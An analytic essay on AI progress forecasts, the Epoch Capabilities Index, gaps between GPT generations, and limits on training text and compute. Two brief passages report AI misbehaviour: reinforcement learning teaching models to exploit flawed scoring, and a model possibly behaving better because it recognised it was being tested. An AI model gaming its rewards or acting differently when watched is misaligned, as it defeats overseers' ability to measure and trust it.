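Kokotajlo now works at the AI Futures Project, which still forecasts in this way but estimates the requirement from what models can do. The project tries to estimate how much effective compute would produce an automated coder, an AI that a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers to do so. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that they had set this level using METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. They concede it is unclear which length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length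 does.

The first quantity therefore still rests heavily on judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo reduced the required task length from three years to one after being impressed by a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. With the time horizon doubling every four months, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months. This shift is small compared with a decade, but a sceptic could just as easily raise the requirement to a length that no trend would reach for many years.

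### Several drivers at once

Rudi C thought that the supply of good data and clever tricks had run out. Todd's article, first published in March 2025, identifies four drivers of progress and argues that all of them would continue until 2028. This argument answers Rudi C's worry without having to show that any particular method will last.

Developers could first scale up pretraining. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, by around 2028 they could train a model with about 300,000 times as much as GPT-4, the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to reason. It had only just begun to work on a large scale, so developers could expand it quickly. 80,000 Hours estimates that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, spent only about $1 million on compute for this stage of its R1 model, while larger companies could afford billions. A model can also produce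 its own training material by attempting many problems and keeping the solutions that a computer has verified.

Another driver is longer reasoning. OpenAI found that its o1 model kept getting more accurate on programming problems as it reasoned for up to 100 times longer than normal. The last driver is better agent software, which gives a model tools, a memory and a loop in which to plan and act.

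Small gains in reliability on each step can greatly improve an agent's chance of finishing a long task. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. Steady improvement on single steps can therefore look like a sudden leap in useful work, which is one reason a modest capability gap on one measure may be a large gap on another.

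The events of 2024 fit Todd's argument well. As the gains from pretraining seemed to shrink, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn GPT-4o into o1, which scored 70% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, about as well as people with doctorates in the relevant fields. GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing. Pretraining has since grown more slowly, though 80,000 Hours attributes this to developers finding better uses for their compute. All four drivers were still working in October 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

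The argument is weaker if the drivers can fail together. If each had a 30% chance of stalling before 2028 and the four were independent, the chance of all of them stalling would be under 1%. But all four need compute, money and skilled researchers, so a financial crisis or a war over Taiwan, where nearly all the best AI chips are made, could slow them at the same time. If such a common cause has a 20% chance of stopping all four, the chance that they all stall is about 21%, and adding a fifth or sixth driver would barely reduce it.

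The drivers also work best on tasks with checkable answers, which is the weakness behind the missing-abilities argument. 80,000 Hours regards this as the strongest case against its own view. If AI makes programming ten times faster but cannot help with the messier half of an engineer's job, the engineer's total output less than doubles. Todd replies that models are improving at messy work too, from a lower starting point, and that researchers tend to find a new driver every year or two. The second point rests on only a few cases, and the pattern may not last once budgets stop growing so fast.

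Todd argues that spending, chip production and the research workforce cannot keep growing at their present rates much beyond 2030, so either AI becomes good enough by then to sustain its own progress or progress slows markedly. This limits how far anyone can extend the compute calculation, since the ten-year figures in the table assume a constant pace. Even so, Todd puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at more than 50%.

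### How much acceleration the forecasts need

Neither the missing-skills exercise nor the compute calculation requires progress to speed up. The exercise supports a forecast of dangerous AI within ten years if developers fill the remaining gaps at any point in that time. With growth of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and no help from AI with the research, the compute calculation gives a 58% chance within ten years on the even spread and 35% on the more sceptical one.

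In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave one of the fastest forecasts, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence within a year. They thought 2027 was the most likely year, although their median dates were somewhat later. Such rapid progress depends on AI doing much of the research itself. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected progress to slow as compute and staff grew more slowly, before accounting for AI's own contribution to research.

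In the same group's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers at some point in 2027. Extending the recent pace gives a date before the end of that year, but METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is already about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI's contribution. If the pace fell back to the historical rate, the remaining progress would take about twice as long, moving the date to early 2029. The 2027 forecast would then be seriously wrong, but AI would still replace the best researchers almost eight years before December 2036. Doubts about runaway self-improvement are therefore a much better reason to reject the 2027 date than to expect a safe decade.

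## How large the gaps between generations have been

Rudi C expected GPT-5.5 to be ahead of GPT-4 by about as much as GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-3.5. On a scale that combines many tests, GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-4 was about two and a half times GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5. How much this counts against the forecast depends on whether a point at the top of the scale represents the same gain in capability as a point at the bottom, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does.

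### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Few tests are suitable for comparing all three generations directly, because the models' abilities are so far apart. The research group Epoch AI notes that later models had almost perfect scores on most of the tests that GPT-3 could partly do. OpenAI's o3 scored 93% on MMLU, and its o4-mini scored 99% on HumanEval, a programming test. But GPT-3.5 would score close to zero on a test hard enough to challenge GPT-5.5.

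The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by linking tests through the models that took more than one of them. Suppose one model took only an easy test and another took only a hard one. If several other models took both, their scores show how much harder the second test is, and this makes the first two models comparable. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that

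score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, which Epoch reports as its ECI, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope, α, measures how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

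Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4). WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150 it should score 59% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but 13 on ARC-AGI, so the same improvement in a model can look gradual on one test and sudden on the other.

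A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and gives a count of 264 models with a score. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so if newer models score higher, that comes from the test results.

The formula fits the data equally well if every C and D rises by the same amount, or if the whole scale stretches and the slopes shrink to match. Epoch therefore chooses the zero and the size of a point by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores can be meaningful, so a model that scores 150 is not 50% more capable than one that scores 100.

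A single number also doesn't show what each model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

### Scoring the forecast

In the ECI scores that Epoch AI used for a September 2026 analysis, GPT-3.5 Turbo (the June 2023 version) has 112.95, GPT-4 (March 2023) has 126.19 and GPT-5.5 has 158.67. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 is therefore 32.5 points, about 2.5 times the 13.2-point gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

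OpenAI sold several models under each of the older names, and the ratio depends on which ones are compared.

| GPT-3.5 Turbo version | GPT-4 version | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | March 2023 | 13.2 | 32.5 | 2.5 |
| January 2024 | March 2023 | 11.9 | 32.5 | 2.7 |
| November 2023 | March 2023 | 8.0 | 32.5 | 4.1 |
| June 2023 | June 2023 | 9.0 | 36.8 | 4.1 |
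| January 2024 | June 2023 | 7.6 | 36.8 | 4.8 |
| November 2023 | June 2023 | 3.7 | 36.8 | 9.9 |

The pair in the first row is the most favorable to Rudi C. The November 2023 and January 2024 versions did not exist when Rudi C wrote, and excluding them leaves ratios of 2.5 and 4.1.

The September analysis leaves out models released before 2023, so it has no score for the original GPT-3.5 of March 2022. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI gives that model 118.62 and GPT-4 125.80, a gap of 7.2 points. GPT-5, at 150, was 24.2 points above GPT-4, or 3.4 times the earlier gap. But the 90% intervals for the early scores are wide, from about 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5 and about 115 to 133 for GPT-4, so the size of the gap between those two models is not well known.

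The intervals in the September data are narrower: 105.1 to 117.6 for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 120.8 to 130.1 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and 156.4 to 161.5 for GPT-5.5. The values most favorable to Rudi C's forecast are the lowest for GPT-3.5, the highest for GPT-4 and the lowest for GPT-5.5. They give gaps of about 25 and 26 points, which would make the forecast right. The opposite choices give gaps of about 3 and 41 points, a ratio of 13. Either extreme would require large errors in all three estimates, each in a particular direction, so a ratio of exactly 1 is possible but unlikely.

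The name "GPT-5.5" also covers several models. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.71, which raises the ratio to 2.7. GPT-5.5 Instant, a version meant for quick answers, scored 143.56. That is only 17.4 points above GPT-4, or 1.3 times the earlier gap, so the forecast was nearly right for this version. The scores of these two versions differ by 18 points, more than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Companies choose the version numbers, and a higher number does not always mean a more capable model. GPT-5.1, for example, scored very slightly below GPT-5.

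One way to avoid relying on model names is to find when any model first led GPT-4 by 13.2 points, the gain Rudi C expected to take four years. OpenAI's o1 did so in December 2024, 17 months after the comment, and o3-mini followed a few weeks later. The April 2025 list of doubts called o3-mini's lead over GPT-4 moderate, like GPT-4's over GPT-3.5, and the two leads were similar, at 15.3 and 13.2 points. But the step from GPT-4 to o3-mini took less than two years, and GPT-5.5 added another 17 points in the 15 months after o3-mini.

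The scores may also explain why GPT-5 disappointed so many people. It scored 23.8 points higher than GPT-4 but only 2.5 higher than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Anyone who had kept up with the latest models saw a small improvement, because most of the gains since GPT-4 had come in models with other names.

Rudi C said nothing about the pace after GPT-5.5, but the simplest way to extend the forecast is to assume that later gaps keep coming at the same rate. One gap of 13.2 points every four years is 3.3 points a year. At that rate, scores would rise from GPT-4's 126 in 2023 to about 159 in 2033, roughly what GPT-5.5 scored in 2026. If this extension is fair, a decade of progress at the expected pace took about three years.

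That undermines the argument from slow progress, though a sceptic who puts the dangerous level far above 159 can accept all these figures.

### Whether progress sped up

Epoch fits one straight line to the reasoning models that set a new record when they came out, and another to non-reasoning models. The non-reasoning line covers ten models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and rises by 6 points a year. The reasoning line covers 13 models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and rises by 14 points a year. When the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher, at 137.3 compared with 132.6.

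At Rudi C's pace, the best models of April 2026 would have led GPT-4 by about 10 points. If the trend for non-reasoning models had continued, they would have led it by about 17. GPT-5.5 actually led it by 32. Rudi C was somewhat too pessimistic about the methods of 2023. GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, was 11.4 points above GPT-4 in less than two years, nearly the whole gap that Rudi C had allowed for four. But most of the forecast's error came from not expecting a new method.

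From December 2026 to December 2036, 14 points a year would add about ten and a half gaps the size of the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Six points a year would add four and a half, and Rudi C's pace would add two and a half. The highest figure is not very reliable because it comes from the reasoning line, which rests on only 21 months of data.

A close fit to past scores can also mislead, since a more flexible curve will nearly always fit them better than a simple one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted later scores. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a definite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, compared its predictions with scores from roughly the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process.

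The analysis covered four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index built from WeirdML. On the first three, progress had clearly sped up since 2023. The best predictions came from fitting separate lines to non-reasoning and reasoning models, with a sudden jump between them and progress two to three times as fast afterwards. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well. The data therefore do not show whether progress sped up once, in 2024, or was still speeding up in 2026, and the two possibilities lead to very different forecasts for 2036.

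The researchers found the same acceleration when they counted each new record and when they filled in daily values between records. With the daily values, a company could not make progress look faster by dividing the same improvement among more models, so frequent releases do not explain the result.

The date of the change is less certain. Epoch's earlier analysis dated the ECI's acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model appeared, and found that the index rose 90% faster from then on. It dated a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. Reasoning models are still a plausible main cause. In the same period, AI companies used more reinforcement learning and more computing power at inference, and the effects of these changes are hard to separate using statistics on test scores.

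WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line predicted its scores best. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts at submitting working code and gives it no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies have not trained their models for such tight limits. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could have missed a real acceleration.

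The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked, and Epoch warns that progress in other work may not have sped up as much. Newport may therefore be right that the newer training methods bring narrow gains, but the gains in programming and mathematics have been much larger than he suggested in 2025.

### Gaps measured by the length of tasks

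Measured by METR's time horizon, however, the gaps from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 were about equal, much as Rudi C's argument assumes. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. That is 5.2 doublings in the nearly three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and 4.6 in the two years and five months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or about one every six months in both periods.

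But the gaps are about equal only when measured as ratios. If GPT-4's time horizon counts as one unit, GPT-3's is 0.03 and GPT-5's is 25, so the first gap is just under one unit and the second is 24. GPT-5 was therefore a slightly smaller advance than GPT-4 when measured as a ratio, but about 25 times as large when measured as a difference.

The same ambiguity affects the ECI, because it rises with time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon. Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of time horizon. By that rule, GPT-5's 23.8-point lead over GPT-4 implies a time horizon about 27 times as long. This is close to the measured 25, but the check is weak because the rule comes partly from the same models. The rule also implies that GPT-4's time horizon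 would be about 6 times as long as GPT-3.5's, and GPT-5.5's about 90 times as long as GPT-4's. Someone who cares about how much work a model can do unaided may find the 90-fold increase more alarming than a ratio of 2.5.

### Scores since September 2026

Newer models have surpassed GPT-5.5. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Epoch also scores some subjects separately. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics, with a score of 170, but trails it in software engineering, 164 to 167.

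GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161 in the September data. Epoch estimates all the scores together, so a model's score can move by a point or so when new results arrive, even if nobody has tested that model again. A difference of one or two points between models is too small to mean much.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record ECI score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, above the trend that reasoning models had followed before GPT-6 Astra. This is 48 points above GPT-4's 126, but the two scores may not be directly comparable because Epoch had just changed how it calculates the index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a new method that estimates a range of plausible values for every model and benchmark. Both versions fix Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but other models' scores can differ between them.

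Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticised how the new version handles perfect scores. The method cannot use a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch enters 99.9% instead. This choice could matter because the logistic curve is almost flat near the top. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, an expected score of 99.9% puts a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% puts it 22 points above. The choice could affect the best models' positions most, because they have the most perfect scores.

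### Why equal gaps may have no fixed meaning

Two gaps can be called equal only if they are measured on a scale whose units are the same size throughout. Epoch treats the ECI as such a scale. It says that a 10-point rise should in theory be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150, but accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the score.

However, the equal units come from the formula rather than from Epoch's measurements. On a benchmark with a given slope, a rise from 50% to 73% on the logistic curve counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95%. This convention is reasonable, but a slightly different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. The method also assumes that the curves for all benchmarks have the same basic shape and differ only in position and slope. Without that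 assumption, the scores can only rank the models, not determine the distances between them.

People also keep writing new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, because a test that every model passes or fails can't do so. Many benchmarks introduced since 2024 cover mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the skills companies train reasoning models for. As these tests accumulate, measures of "general ability" give more weight to what the newest models do best, so their scores would rise faster even if broader ability did not improve any faster.

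Newer benchmarks also tend to have steeper slopes than older ones, meaning that the same gain in capability raises the score by more. A calculation that underestimates the slope will overestimate the gain in capability. Steady progress could then look like acceleration at about the time the new benchmarks were introduced, which was also about when reasoning models appeared.

METR's time horizon may not independently confirm the acceleration, because it combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, progress will seem to speed up when models move from the short tasks to the longer ones. WeirdML, which does not combine task sets in this way, showed no acceleration. That result is consistent with the speed-up being partly an effect of measurement, but it fits equally well with Epoch's explanation that companies had not trained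 for WeirdML's conditions.

Even a perfect measure of success on tests would not measure usefulness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. An extra 10 points might be worth little to an employer if the model still falls short of the standard, but a great deal if the gain takes the model past it.

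None of this shows that the true gaps were equal. For Rudi C's forecast to be right, each ECI point above GPT-4 would have to be worth only about 41% as much, on average, as each point between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That would be a large distortion, and there is no particular reason to expect one in that direction. Measuring ability by the length of tasks, in hours, would instead stretch the top of the scale. By Epoch's rough conversion, GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-4 would then be about a hundred times GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5.

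Epoch, or anyone with its data, could test some of the doubts by repeating the calculation with several other curves, or by judging each model only on benchmarks older than the model. If GPT-5.5's lead stayed at two or three times the earlier gap every time, it would be hard to dismiss the figure as an effect of the method. However, it would be difficult to judge GPT-5.5 on old benchmarks alone, because it would have near-perfect scores on many of them.

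### What the order of the models still shows

Even if the ECI could only rank models, and not measure the gaps between them, GPT-4 would still clearly rank above GPT-3.5, and GPT-5.5 above GPT-4. In the September data, the 90% intervals for the three main versions do not overlap.

Some gaps also remain comparable. GPT-5.5 ranks above o1, which ranks above GPT-4. On any scale that preserves this order, GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-4 must be larger than o1's lead over GPT-4, because the larger gap contains the smaller one. In Rudi C's forecast, one gap ends at GPT-4 and the other begins there, so the order of the three models involved does not determine which gap is larger.

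The ratio of 2.5 is therefore unsupported, as are the claim that progress doubled in speed and the calculation that GPT-5.5 arrived seven years early. But the sceptical argument is weakened just as much, because without equal units nobody can say that the next generation will bring the same gap as the last, or that the gains since GPT-4 have been shrinking. Rudi C's premise would then be neither true nor false until somebody specified what was being measured.

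The order rules out a plateau in which language models stopped improving altogether after GPT-4 or GPT-5. OpenAI and Google set six more records between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Frequent releases may inflate that number, but even one clear record shows that progress had not stopped.

A forecaster can also predict when a model will reach a fixed level, such as solving a particular set of problems. Anyone can score that forecast without knowing how far apart the models are. If Rudi C had predicted when a model would first complete a specified week-long programming project unaided, there would be little to argue about now.

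Likewise, how dangerous a model is depends on the level of capability it reaches, not on how much it has improved since the last version. Researchers can test whether a model can break into a well-defended computer network by letting it try on a copy of one. The result does not depend on the size of an ECI point or on whether the company calls the model GPT-5.5 or GPT-6.

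## Whether training data and computing power run short

Rudi C expected slow progress after GPT-4, believing that developers had run out of high-quality data and tricks for getting more from a model. The worry about data is reasonable, since larger models need more text and people write a limited amount. But GPT-4's training probably used a small part of the usable text, and companies have since improved their models in ways that need little more of it. Computing power may be the tighter limit, because its growth depends on budgets that cannot keep multiplying for another ten years.

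### How much text a larger model needs

Under the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, making a model larger without adding training text soon improves it little. They studied how best to divide a fixed amount of training compute between model size and text, and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. This is known as the Chinchilla rule, after the model they trained to test it.

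Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a run with N parameters and D tokens uses C = 6ND operations. If D = 20N, then

D = √(20C/6)

and a hundred times as much compute requires ten times as much text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, applied the rule to GPT-4. Outside estimates put its training compute at around 5 × 10^25 operations, which corresponds to about 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 10 trillion words. A run with a thousand times as much compute would need about 400 trillion tokens.

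Companies often use more text than the rule recommends, because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run afterwards. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that the leading models use up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as the rule recommends. A 100-fold increase requires ten times as much text for the same training compute.

### When the text would run out

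In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues revised their forecast, starting from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they estimated that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is too poor to be useful. Villalobos and colleagues judged that, after removing duplicates, developers could train on 10% to 40% of it without making their models much worse. But a model can learn more from text it has already read, and they counted repetition as worth up to five times the original amount. With both adjustments, they put the effective stock at around 300 trillion tokens.

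The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. If that continued, a single training run would need the whole stock of available text between 2026 and 2032, with a median estimate of 2028. If developers used five times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends, the date would be a year earlier.

The size of the stock affects the forecast less than one might expect. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, a stock ten times as large would last only about two and a half years longer. The growth rate matters about as much. Across the forecast's 95% interval for that rate, demand would take between three and five and a half years to grow from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens.

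On these figures, GPT-4's 13 trillion training tokens were about 4% of the effective stock, so it had not used up the data. A defender of Rudi C might reply that ordinary web pages are not high-quality data, and that GPT-4 had already been trained on most of the good books and papers. But careful filtering can make up for a poorer source. One team extracted 5 trillion tokens from web pages, and models trained on them were better than models trained on hand-picked sources.

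Companies rarely say how much text they use now, but there is indirect evidence. If text were running short, new models would stop getting better at predicting it. In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Both used pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761, or about 47%.

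*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This looks like evidence against a data shortage, but some of the acceleration may come from timing. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power almost at once.

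OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code, so the results may not hold for other kinds of text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that it is.

Anthropic's figures come from different data, so they provide a check. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post, reports that Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in June 2024 and stayed there until February 2025. The loss has since reached 0.237 in Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, and 0.225 in an unreleased model from November 2026. Since February 2025 it has fallen by about 0.03 a year, much the same rate as before June 2024. These figures don't support a sevenfold acceleration, but they also show no sign of the text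 running out.

### Getting more from limited data

The simplest way to stretch a collection of text is to train on it several times. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments by Niklas Muennighoff and others, who found that a model trained four times on a quarter of a collection can do about as well as one trained once on all of it. But each further pass adds less, and Muennighoff and colleagues estimated that even unlimited repetition is worth only 3 to 15 times the original text. Patel and Han add that dozens of passes over a small, carefully chosen collection give worse results than training on a larger one of lower average quality.

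Outside the public web, social media and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens of text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that using all of it would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. It would also seriously violate users' privacy. Paying people to write general text is too expensive. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

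Villalobos and colleagues estimate that images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and video to 1,350 trillion. Even if each of these tokens were as useful as a token of text, they would delay the shortage by less than two years at the 2024 growth rate. Images and video may still be worth adding, because some experiments have found that training on a mixture of text and other material improves performance on both.

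Synthetic data, meaning text that models write, has no such limit. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models, each round loses some of the variety of human writing, and the text can become more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human text reduces the problem.

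Synthetic data works much better when a program can check it and discard the mistakes. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that solves difficult geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic examples. The value of synthetic data for general text is less clear. Patel and Han say AI companies use it widely, but they did not test whether it can enlarge a training set without making the model worse. If it cannot, they expect the main source of progress in pretraining to stall.

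Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks needs hardly any new text, only problems and a way to mark the answers, and it has the strongest evidence behind it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model from 2025. Their pretraining losses were almost the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of that 22-point gain, which is nearly as large as the ECI gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

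So a shortage of text would not by itself keep later gaps small. It might even make models of a given ability riskier. Kaplan warned that if companies agreed to limit pretraining, they would rely more on reinforcement learning, and a shortage of text would put the same pressure on them. If a task's scoring is flawed, heavy reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit the flaw instead of doing the task.

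Anthropic has some early evidence that stronger pretraining reduces misaligned behaviour. 机器之心 reports that the company measured such behaviour in four models that went through later training at about the same time. The scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only for that reason.

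### GPT-4.5 as a test of pretraining

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 after a very large pretraining effort. It was not a reasoning model, so it is a fairly clean test of what more pretraining could do. Epoch AI gives it an ECI of 137.6, below the 142.7 of o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released two months earlier. Ho and colleagues found the same order on their original scale, with 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 2.28 for o1. These scores alone don't show that pretraining had stopped working.

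The figures that 机器之心 lists suggest otherwise. The scores are from Anthropic's version of the index and differ slightly from Epoch's.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, so the extra pretraining helped. But reasoning training added 15.5 points in o1 and 22 in o3, with about the same level of pretraining. At the time, reinforcement learning was the better use of a company's money. Pretraining had not reached its limit, though, since the loss fell four times as far between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra as between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

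Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 on the ECI, 21 points higher than GPT-4.5, which shows how much the later stages of training improved in 14 months.

It is unclear how long reinforcement learning can make up for weaker pretraining. Pachocki argues that the various methods of building AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. Raschka similarly says that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and learns to use it in later training. If they are right, reinforcement learning will eventually stop improving a given pretrained model, and a shortage of text would then slow progress. The 22-point rise from GPT-4o to o3 shows only that this limit was not close in 2025.

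However, a lower loss does not reliably bring a proportionate gain in capability. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026, but measures of capability have not accelerated nearly as much. Researchers disagree about why.

### Mixture-of-experts models and better algorithms

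Rudi C named only one trick, ensembling, and an ensemble of ten models takes ten times as much computing power to run as a single model. Rudi C may have been thinking of mixture-of-experts models, since unconfirmed reports in mid-2023 described GPT-4 as one.

In a mixture-of-experts model, many of the layers contain separate blocks of parameters called experts. For each token, a small component called a router scores every expert and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The model then adds up their outputs, weighted by score. If a layer has 64 experts and the router picks four, each token uses a sixteenth of that layer's expert parameters. A developer can therefore make a model much larger, so that it can store more knowledge, without much increasing the compute per token.

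Developers can keep refining mixture-of-experts designs by varying the number of experts, their size and how the router chooses between them. Patel and Han see these designs as one of the innovations that made much larger training runs practical.

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. Villalobos and colleagues used an earlier estimate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a wide uncertainty interval. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer estimate by Ho and colleagues of about sixfold a year. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and November 2026, the same amount of compute would have become about 30 times as effective at the earlier rate and about 700 times as effective at the newer one. The estimates differ widely, but both imply that researchers had not run out of useful algorithmic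 improvements by 2023.

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities over the previous few years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than twice the estimate for GPT-4.

This also helps explain why the text has not run out. Under the Chinchilla rule, a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 18 trillion tokens. The same run with 100 times as many tokens per parameter would need about 180 trillion, still well below the estimated stock. Villalobos and colleagues expected the text to run out when training runs reached about 5 × 10^28 operations, 500 times as many as in this example.

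However, much of what people count as algorithmic progress is better data. Patel and Han took the public training methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on every combination of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for better models. The early collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The later ones drew on the whole web and were built with software trained to recognise useful text.

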